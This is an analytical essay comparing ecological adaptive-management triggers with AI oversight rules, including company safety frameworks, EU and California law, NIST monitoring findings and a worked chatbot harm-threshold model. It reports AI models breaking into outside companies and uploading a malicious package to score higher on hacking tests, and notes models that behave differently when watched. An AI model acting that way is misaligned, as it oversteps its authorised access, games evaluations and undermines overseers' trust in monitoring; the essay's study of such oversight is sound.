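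Many ecosystems also respond slowly. Studying how different policies affect wildfires could take decades, far longer than most officials stay in their jobs. Laws can be even slower to change. Månsson and colleagues describe how the barnacle goose in Europe went from threatened to superabundant in three or four decades, helped by legal protection. That protection now prevents managers from setting a goal to reduce its numbers, although hunters may still shoot species that are much less common. In the terms used earlier, the law had no green trigger. For the pink-footed goose, by contrast, several countries agreed on a population target and coordinated their hunting quotas, and the population is approaching the target.

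Officials often have good reasons to keep their discretion. A manager who publishes rival hypotheses admits not knowing the answer, and one who publishes a threshold gives critics a way to prove the policy failed. Johnson and Pine argue that agencies reward caution and procedural compliance, and over time promote people who are good at both. They wrote from experience and collected no new data, but Walters also listed decision makers' unwillingness to admit uncertainty as one of his three main causes of failure.

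Falling water levels in Lake Powell have made it easier for smallmouth bass, a nonnative predator, to pass through Glen Canyon Dam and threaten native fish downstream in the Grand Canyon. Johnson and Pine warn that institutions in this position tend to want a single authoritative forecast of how bad the invasion will be and which measure will stop it. They propose that managers instead set out competing hypotheses, monitor for evidence that distinguishes between them, and state beforehand how that evidence will change their actions.

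Often, nobody has the job of making the program happen either. Walters's third cause was a lack of people willing to do the hard work of planning and running it. Johnson and Pine want agencies to create a permanent post for a "decision analyst" with no policy agenda, who would keep scientists, officials and interest groups working on the same decision. They also want a written record of the objectives, models, actions and results, updated every cycle, so that the program doesn't depend on one person's memory. These remedies make sense when a program is neglected, but less so when people oppose it. On the Missouri River, a formal committee gave farmers, tribes, states and others a voice in the recovery of endangered species, but some members still worked outside it to block measures they disliked.

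Many legal scholars blame environmental law, and Biber (2013), in *Adaptive Management and the Future of Environmental Law*, sets out their two main complaints. Environmental reviews and lawsuits make each decision expensive, which discourages agencies from revisiting it. Strict prohibitions can also rule out useful experiments, such as one that puts a few members of an endangered species at risk to learn how to save the rest. Biber still opposes rewriting environmental law to give agencies more flexibility, because flexibility has drawbacks too and there are many questions that adaptive management can't answer. The evidence so far mostly supports him. Legal and institutional obstacles were a small share of those that Månsson and colleagues counted, and an agency wouldn't need a change in the law to fix the gaps that Fischman and Ruhl found.

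### Tests of suitability

Some of these failures were predictable, because the problem never suited the method. The US Department of the Interior's technical guide (2009) offers a way to check beforehand. In Johnson and Pine's summary, an agency should be able to answer yes to seven questions:

1. Does it have legal authority over the problem?
2. Will the same kind of decision come up repeatedly?
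3. Can the people affected compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives?
4. Can the agency list the actions it might take?
5. Can scientists build plausible models of how the system will respond, and quantify the main uncertainties?
6. Can monitoring track the state of the system, test the models' predictions and measure progress?
7. Can the agency change its decisions in response to what it learns?

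If any answer is no, the agency should consider another approach. Johnson and Pine would require written answers and a senior manager's signature before anyone could call a program adaptive. They expect this requirement alone to eliminate most cases where agencies use the term only as a label.

Duck hunting passes all seven. A plan to open a mine might fail the second, since the owner can't undo the excavation and try again. Decisions about how fast to dig or how to treat waste water might still pass. The questions are also hard to answer for a technology so new that nobody can say what might go wrong. Johnson and Pine consider adaptive management a poor fit for such "deep" uncertainty, because managers can't design monitoring to choose between explanations that nobody has thought of.

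The seven questions concern whether an agency can learn, and none directly addresses whether learning is worth the danger. Robin Gregory, Dan Ohlson and Joseph Arvai had included this in their 2006 criteria, which covered the problem's scale in space and time, the kinds of uncertainty, the support of institutions and interest groups, and the costs, benefits and risks of the approach. Even a well-designed experiment could do badly on the last criterion if the species had only one small population.

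The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2014) directly addressed danger in *Sustain Our Sounds v New Zealand King Salmon*. The company wanted new salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a network of coastal inlets. Fish farms release nitrogen, and enough of it could make the clear water rich in nutrients and algae. The board of inquiry said this would be an ecological disaster, though most experts thought it unlikely. Everyone agreed that baseline data on water quality were inadequate, and nobody had modeled the farms at their maximum size. The board still approved four of the nine proposed sites, subject to adaptive management. A community group, Sustain Our Sounds, appealed.

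The farms were to grow in stages. At Waitata, one of the sites, the company could start with 3,000 tonnes of fish feed a year and add at most 1,000 tonnes at a time, up to 6,000. Before each increase, it had to operate at the existing level for at least three years, meet every environmental standard and show no statistically significant rise in seabed enrichment over the previous year. Reaching the maximum would take at least nine years. If the farm breached the standards, the company had to cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish.

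The Court set out a test in two parts. There must first be enough evidence to give reasonable assurance that adaptive management will reduce the uncertainty and control the risk that remains. The Court borrowed a phrase from an Australian judge, Brian Preston, who had written that adaptive management is not a "suck it and see" approach. If the evidence is sufficient, the decision maker then weighs the gravity of the risk, the importance of the activity, the degree of uncertainty, and how far adaptive management would reduce both risk and uncertainty. For that last and most important point, the Court accepted four factors that the board had drawn from earlier cases, "at least in this case":

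1. "there will be good baseline information about the receiving environment". The Court said it would normally expect this before adaptive management begins. It made an allowance here because the company could not install any structures until the local council had approved a baseline report.
2. "the conditions provide for effective monitoring of adverse effects using appropriate indicators". An independent person would write the monitoring reports, a panel of experts would review them, and the council would have to approve them.
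3. "thresholds are set to trigger remedial action before the effects become overly damaging". The company would have to respond to any significant shift in the water's condition, well before the disaster the board feared.
4. "effects that might arise can be remedied before they become irreversible". The board had made no explicit finding on this, but the Court inferred one from its approval of the conditions.

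The Court rejected the appeal. Its four factors are clear and demanding, but it applied two of them generously. First, the numerical thresholds for water quality didn't exist yet. An expert had advised that nutrient levels varied too much to set them without about three years of monitoring, so the board set objectives in words and a procedure for adding the numbers later. This is reasonable when data are scarce, but it means the parties negotiate the numbers after the company has its permit. Second, the Court left reversibility to inference, and it is too important for that. When Sustain Our Sounds questioned whether the monitoring and remedies would work in practice, the Court answered that the board had made no legal error by relying on their proper implementation. The reviews suggest this reliance is often misplaced.

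The Court also said that even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species may make adaptive management unavailable, while a larger risk of milder harm may leave room for it. Whether adaptive management suits the hypothetical wind farm, with its baseline, regular carcass searches and yellow light at 30 deaths, depends on how many bats live on the ridge. If there are tens of thousands, curtailment can stop the losses in time for the population to recover. If there are only 20, the same monitoring and triggers fail the fourth factor, because the whole population could die before the estimate reached 30.

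## What must AI developers monitor and act on today?

The permit for the hypothetical wind farm specifies what the company must count, how many dead bats are too many, and what the company must then do and by when. It also lets the regulator check the count and punish breaches. In December 2026, AI developers work under laws, a European code of practice and policies they wrote themselves. Some of these rules are triggered by what a model can do, which developers measure mainly before release, and others by harm observed after release. None of the main ones sets a rate of observed harm at which a developer must restrict a model.

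### Capability triggers before release

The company policies grew out of the "if-then commitment", whose general form Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and will delay the model until they are. For a wind farm, the equivalent would be a rule that turbines above a certain height need a device to keep bats away before they start operating. The operator could apply this rule by checking a turbine's height, without counting dead bats.

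Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe;
- replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon of that kind;
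- plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on the model heavily and give it access to sensitive systems; or
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

Only the fourth threshold has numbers. Anthropic will consider it crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. For example, if progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind models by nine each year, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81.

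Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February, and the July revision raises a problem also seen at San Onofre. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed from a factor of nine a year to a factor of three, but the tools keep it at nine. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, because two years at a factor of three also give nine (3 × 3 = 9), but it is no faster than before. Comparing it only with the past would miss the effect, as it would have with the kelp. Anthropic decided that steady progress does not cross the threshold, however much of it comes from AI. It wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". That aim is reasonable, but AI might take over much of the research without crossing the threshold.

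The policy doesn't specify the tests in advance either. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests that did so and instead required a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that tests specified in advance can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. These difficulties are real, but a developer that chooses its tests after seeing the model may favor those it passes, even unintentionally. The San Onofre committee had a similar freedom when it chose among transformations of its data.

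Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold has also become harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6. This resembles the reversed burden of proof described for Plum Creek.

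Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or had the matching safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its argument is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. For a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it now promises to delay in two situations:

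1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Outsiders would struggle to verify either condition. Neither applies if several companies are racing and some have weak safeguards, which is when a firm commitment would be most useful.

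OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" level, at which OpenAI needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has similar thresholds and adds one for harmful manipulation. It also sets lower alert thresholds to warn that a model is approaching a main threshold. Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

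The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. For the most powerful models, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and describe in advance the safeguards for each tier. If they find a model's risk unacceptable, they must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding, restricting or withdrawing it.

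Signatories must also choose "trigger points" for evaluating a model again, such as a date, an amount of computing power, a wider group of users or access to new tools. For example, a developer that has listed new tools as a trigger point must run another evaluation when it lets a chatbot control users' computers, though this can be lighter than the full evaluation. Trigger points like this work like the ones on the Columbia River, where crossing a threshold led first to more study.

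### Incident reports after release

Article 72 of the AI Act is the part of EU law most like a wind farm's carcass searches. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must write a monitoring plan, collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. But the Act doesn't set a threshold, such as a rate of wrongful rejections, at which the provider must suspend the system.

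Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident to the national authority immediately after establishing that its system caused it, or probably did. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action.

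These two articles have little practical effect so far. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into regulated products until August 2, 2028, according to the EU Council's statement *Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But the article that defines a high-risk system is among those postponed, so the monitoring rules have almost nothing to apply to yet.

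Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Under Article 55 they must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". The code of practice adds deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission's AI Office took on its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Omnibus left this date in place. The Commission can now fine these providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act doesn't specify how much harm would lead the Commission to do so.

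California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if someone is injured or killed as a result, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a usual deadline of 72 hours.

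SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal force to promises that were previously voluntary. But Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 through separate documents, so a promise that appears only in the policy may be harder for California to enforce.

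All these reporting rules start with an individual event, so they can miss harm that is spread thinly over many people. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot, and its advice raises the share who lose their savings to fraud each year from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Of the 110,000 victims each year, 10,000 would then be due to the advice. Nobody can tell from a single case whether that person would have lost the money anyway, so the provider may never establish the probable link between the chatbot and the loss that would require a report. Detecting the increase would take a baseline and a reference group.

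The table puts the same six questions to each instrument. The first four rows concern capabilities, and the last four concern incidents.

| Instrument | Indicator | Threshold | Required action | Deadline | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Model's capabilities | Mostly in words | Safeguards, with delay promised in two situations | Risk report every 3–6 months | Required in limited cases | None in the policy |
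| OpenAI's framework | Model's capabilities | In words | Safeguards | Before release, or during development at the Critical level | At the company's discretion | None in the framework |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Model's capabilities | In words, with earlier alerts | Approved case for safety | Before general release | At the company's discretion | None in the framework |
| EU code, risk tiers | Mainly model's capabilities | Set by the developer, but measurable | Safeguards, or withholding or withdrawing the model | Before release, with later re-evaluation | AI Office, and usually independent evaluators | Indirect, through the AI Act |
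| AI Act, high-risk systems | Performance data and serious incidents | One serious incident | Report, investigate and correct | 2–15 days | National authorities | Set by each country |
| AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Serious incidents | One serious incident | Report the incident and possible remedies | 2–15 days under the code | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | One incident | Report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | State emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation |
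| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incidents | One incident | Report | 72 hours | State oversight office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The capability triggers can stop a release, but they depend largely on a company's judgment of its own model. The incident rules have firmer deadlines and are backed by public authorities, but they mainly require a report, whereas turbines slow down after a wind farm's yellow light.

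### What NIST found about monitoring

Regulators who wanted to set harm thresholds now would have trouble, because the methods for measuring harm are immature. In April and May 2025, a center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, combines what the participants said with a review of 87 papers. It catalogs problems, several of which concern the basic parts of a trigger.

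Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They asked whether anyone had established baselines for performance, and saw a need for "deviation thresholds" that would prompt a correction or review. They were also unsure what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. A company can therefore have good data on a problem but no agreed response to it, as the Australian government did with the Christmas Island pipistrelle.

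Estimating how much harm goes unseen is harder still. Ecologists can plant carcasses to estimate how many their searchers miss, but a company measuring how often its model is wrong needs correct answers for comparison, and after deployment these may be late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Harm that journalists don't cover goes uncounted, just as carcasses would if searchers checked only the ground beside the access road.

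The information is also divided among companies. A developer may not know how people use its model in another firm's product unless that firm monitors the use and shares what it learns. Privacy law and contracts can prevent it from doing so, and records of conversations may contain private details. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents and pointed out that customers may not pay for monitoring. Rao and colleagues add that some models behave differently when they detect a test or a monitor, which would make the measurements misleading.

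The workshops collected experts' opinions and did not audit companies, so they can't show how common each problem is. They also took place before the EU published its code and California passed SB 53. But those rules mostly tell developers to monitor and report, without supplying the missing baselines or methods.

### The break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, models caused real harm during tests of their hacking skills. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a test. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Gangwar notes in *Anthropic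 has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public software library for the Python programming language. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions.

The companies responded after the incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training its own model. None of the three company frameworks had stated how serious such a break-in must be before training stops, or what evidence would allow training to resume. Fortune (2026) reports that the incidents also prompted more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter. They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary.

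The incident rules also may not cover the break-ins, in which the companies' models entered other organizations' computers without permission. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the companies disclosed neither. Deception counts only if a model uses it against its own developer, and Anthropic said it had found no such deception. Both companies could therefore argue that they had nothing to report to California.

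In the EU, the argument is about whether the AI Act covers such tests. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that reached real companies by accident is hard to place in either category. Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that the AI Office had begun looking into both companies by mid-October, and that lawyers disputed how far its powers extended.

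Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers in early December and that formal investigations could begin that month. That was more than four months after the first disclosures. A fine should wait until investigators have established the facts, but a temporary restriction doesn't have to. For example, a rule fixed in advance could have suspended all tests of hacking skills after the first confirmed break-in, until someone independent had checked that the test computers weren't connected to the internet.

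### Anthropic's pause

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary restraints in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, summarizes them:

- Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until its classifiers improve. Classifiers are programs that detect attempts to misuse a model.
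- It has limited its own use of one frontier model until it has done more testing.
- It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable.

Models already on sale remain available. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard.

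These restraints support discretion. Since April, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. A company that acts only when a written threshold requires it might have released the models on schedule. Kolt and colleagues' case for open-ended standards depends on decisions like these.

But Anthropic also decides when its restrictions end. The release pause ends when the classifiers have improved, but the announcement gave no measure of improvement, such as the share of known attacks they must block. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the training delay may continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Neither restriction has a reversion trigger like those in wind permits, so nobody outside the company can tell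 whether it lifted them too soon. The 14-day wait does have a fixed length, although Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days.

The size of the response is also open to dispute. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland also estimates that keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI automates its own research would postpone one later milestone by about two weeks and another by about four. These figures measure only how long capabilities would be postponed, but Amodei's stated purpose for the delay was to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Six weeks of good security work could be valuable even if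 capabilities arrived on the same day.

Amodei also wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects that contested judgments will be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too weak. A threshold for observed harm would have the same problem when the harm is hard to measure. It would be easier to apply to events that people can confirm directly, such as a break-in.

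### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have been able to see more of what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

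In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may matter little for a yearly review, but it could make a warning about a model that millions of people already use come too late to be useful.

This access improves on the reviews that Anthropic's policy guarantees. The policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's independent trust can also request a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

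The San Onofre committee reported to a commission with legal powers, and a bank examiner reports to a regulator. METR's staff can publish a warning about a model, but Anthropic decides whether to restrict it unless a public authority intervenes.

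## What would a pre-registered trigger for an AI system look like?

A pre-registered trigger would specify in advance what must be done after a warning like METR's. Suppose a company is about to release a new version of a chat assistant that runs on its own servers. It wants to guard against replies that worsen a user's mental-health crisis, so it sets a ceiling of 20 harmful conversations per million and checks a random sample of one million conversations a week. The company and its numbers are invented, but it draws on real published rates and methods.

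### Choosing what to count

Such crises arise in a tiny share of conversations but affect many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts weekly users at more than one billion. If the 0.15 percent share has held, it now amounts to about 1.5 million people a week.

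These figures count users in distress, not harmful replies. OpenAI also reported that an update had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its standards, but it gave no absolute rate. A 65 percent cut could take the rate from 100 per million conversations to 35, which is above the invented ceiling of 20, or from 10 to 3.5, which is well below it. The ceiling is easier to judge as a share of crisis conversations. If 500 of every million conversations involve a crisis, it allows a harmful reply in 4 percent of them.

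Nobody can tell from a transcript whether a reply made someone worse. The company can only count replies that clinicians think likely to do so, and clinicians disagree. Those who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, report 97 percent agreement in an audit of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, but their clinicians mainly had to decide whether a conversation involved a risk of suicide or self-harm. A trigger needs a definition closer to that kind of question. The company therefore counts a conversation only if the user shows signs of a crisis and the assistant does at least one of these things:

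- gives information that would help the user carry out self-harm or suicide;
- encourages the user to do it;
- agrees with a delusion that is frightening the user;
- fails to point to human help after the user states an intention to act.

The last item is deliberately narrow and does not count every missing referral, though that would be easy to check. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. But in one of the three failures that Stamatis and colleagues found, the chatbot gave no hotline number and the user wrote afterward that the urge to self-harm had gone away.

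The company also has to decide how much of a user's history the clinicians see. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside an earlier conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short safety notes about serious risks and keeps the notes for a limited time. If clinicians read each conversation without such notes, they will miss some of the worst replies.

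### The baseline and the comparison group

Before the release, the company monitors the old version for four weeks. Clinicians confirm 24 harmful conversations among four million. If the monitoring finds 60 percent of harmful conversations (*g* = 0.6), the estimated rate is 24 / 0.6 / 4 = 10 per million, with a 95 percent range of about 7 to 15.

The new version has no record yet, but the company can forecast one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI now uses:

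1. Take recent conversations with the old version and remove identifying details.
2. Delete the old version's last reply.
3. Have the new version write a reply in its place.
4. Count how often the new replies are bad.
5. After release, measure the same thing in real use and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports tests with about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger than that. If the invented company forecasts 12 per million, a typical error would put the true rate at 8 or 18, both under the ceiling, but an extreme error could put it far above. The forecast is good enough to justify a cautious release, but it can't replace monitoring.

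Scores on difficult test questions would make a poor baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

After release, the company also needs the equivalent of a reference site. It randomly keeps 10 percent of users on the old version for eight weeks and monitors a million of their conversations a week too. It assigns versions by user rather than by conversation because a crisis can develop over many conversations. If a celebrity's suicide leads more people to seek help from the assistant, harmful replies should rise in both groups.

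AI companies already run comparisons of this kind, known as A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows why they are useful. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly worse than its predecessor on difficult mental-health conversations chosen for testing, but it seemed slightly better with real users. The second result had low statistical confidence, which OpenAI attributed to the rarity of bad replies and the small size of the A/B tests.

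The invented company would face the same difficulty in its first week. Suppose clinicians confirm 24 harmful conversations on the new version and 12 on the old. If the two versions were equally safe, the new one would account for at least 24 of the 36 by chance about 3 percent of the time. After four weeks at these rates, the totals would be 96 and 48, a difference too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

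If both groups reach 24, the new version is probably not the cause, but users are still being harmed, so the ceiling should apply whatever the comparison shows. The comparison is needed to choose the remedy, because going back to the old version helps only if it is doing better.

### Planting harmful conversations

A classifier reads every sampled conversation and flags suspicious ones. Two clinicians then read each flagged conversation, and it counts only if both consider it harmful. To measure *g*, an outside body adds 200 harmful transcripts to the stream without telling the clinicians, as ecologists do with carcasses. The classifier flags 150 and the clinicians confirm 120 of those, so *g* = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. With 200 transcripts, the 95 percent interval for *g* is 0.53 to 0.67.

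A smaller trial would give a much less precise estimate. Stamatis and colleagues asked clinicians to read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the classifier's results. The clinicians found six that involved suicide or self-harm, and the classifier had flagged all six. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 54 to 100 percent. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

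The planted transcripts have to resemble real ones. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of risk, and a safety classifier missed later messages written only in the code. Stamatis and colleagues also note that simulated users tend to be unrealistically agreeable. It would be better for the outside body to take real conversations, remove identifying details, and replace one reply in each with a harmful one. OpenAI's tests suggest that AI models have difficulty distinguishing such material from real conversations. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of simulated ones and nearly 100 percent of traditional test material.

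Planted transcripts test only the monitoring, and detecting a crisis does little good if the alert never arrives. The company therefore also needs test accounts to check that its other safeguards reach the right people. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of this kind of failure.

Neither test covers people whose conversations the company doesn't examine. OpenAI's simulations used only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Wind farm surveys also leave some ground unsearched, but ecologists can estimate how many carcasses fall there. People in crisis may be more likely than others to refuse to share their data, so the company should state which users its rate covers.

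### Setting the threshold

The company borrows the rate trigger from wind-farm permits but tests one week at a time instead of three years. It uses the Jeffreys prior and sets α′ at 0.01, so the trigger fires when there is less than a 1 percent chance that the true rate is 20 per million or lower.

At the ceiling, a *g* of 0.6 should produce 20 × 0.6 = 12 finds a week. The trigger fires at 21, which implies 21 / 0.6 = 35 harmful conversations per million. With a *g* of only 0.2, the company should expect four finds at the ceiling. The trigger then fires at 10, which implies 50 per million. The weekly chances of firing are:

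| True rate per million | *g* = 0.6, fires at 21 | *g* = 0.2, fires at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 1% |
| 30 | 27% | 8% |
| 40 | 76% | 28% |
| 60 | more than 99% | 76% |

The weaker monitoring misses a doubling of the permitted rate in nearly three weeks out of four. The company could therefore gain from monitoring badly, as noted earlier for Plum Creek. One remedy is to calculate the threshold from the low end of the range for *g*. With 200 planted transcripts, the low end is 0.53, so the company has to act at 19 finds instead of 21. Planting more transcripts would narrow the range and bring the threshold back toward 21, so the company would have a reason to measure *g* well.

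Assuming perfect detection would be much worse, because the trigger would then require 32 finds. If the true *g* were 0.54, the bottom of the range in the Ash study, 32 finds would imply 59 harmful conversations per million, almost three times the ceiling.

Weekly testing creates many chances for a false alarm. An assistant that stayed exactly at the ceiling for a year would have about a 45 percent chance of setting off the trigger at least once. At the old version's rate of 10 per million, a false alarm would be extremely unlikely. The company can make false alarms less likely by aiming for a rate well below the ceiling.

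A larger sample of conversations makes the test more precise. If the company pools the latest four weeks, the trigger fires at 65 finds, or 27 per million. Unlike a wind farm, the company can also increase its evidence tenfold in a week. If it samples ten million conversations in one week, the trigger fires at 147 finds, or about 25 per million.

### The cost of false positives

Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that a classifier does not flag. Even with 99.9 percent specificity, the hypothetical classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations in every million. If the assistant is exactly at the ceiling, clinicians would confirm 12 harmful conversations among more than 1,000 flagged ones. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every flagged conversation, the reading would take about 340 hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs.

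Real classifiers may do worse. The one in the Ash study had a specificity of 99.2 percent, which would mean more than 8,000 false flags per million, although it was looking for crises, not harmful replies. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more dangerous conversations, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. People then have to review the flagged conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

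Clinicians' mistakes can also set off the trigger. If they wrongly confirm just 1 percent of the 1,000 harmless conversations, they add 10 false positives to the 12 real cases. The total of 22 is above the threshold of 21, even though the assistant is within its limit. Requiring both clinicians to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. They may well make the same ones, because users' intentions are often ambiguous, as Anthropic has found in testing its own models. The outside body should therefore also plant harmless but alarming transcripts, to measure how often clinicians confirm them.

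### Harms too rare to count

If a harm occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a sample with no observed harm can't rule out rates below that. In the 600 Ash conversations, clinicians found no user in crisis who had gone without help, so the bound is 0.5 percent, or 5,000 per million. For a million conversations with no observed harm, the bound would be 3 per million with perfect detection, or 5 per million if each harm had a 60 percent chance of being detected (*g* = 0.6).

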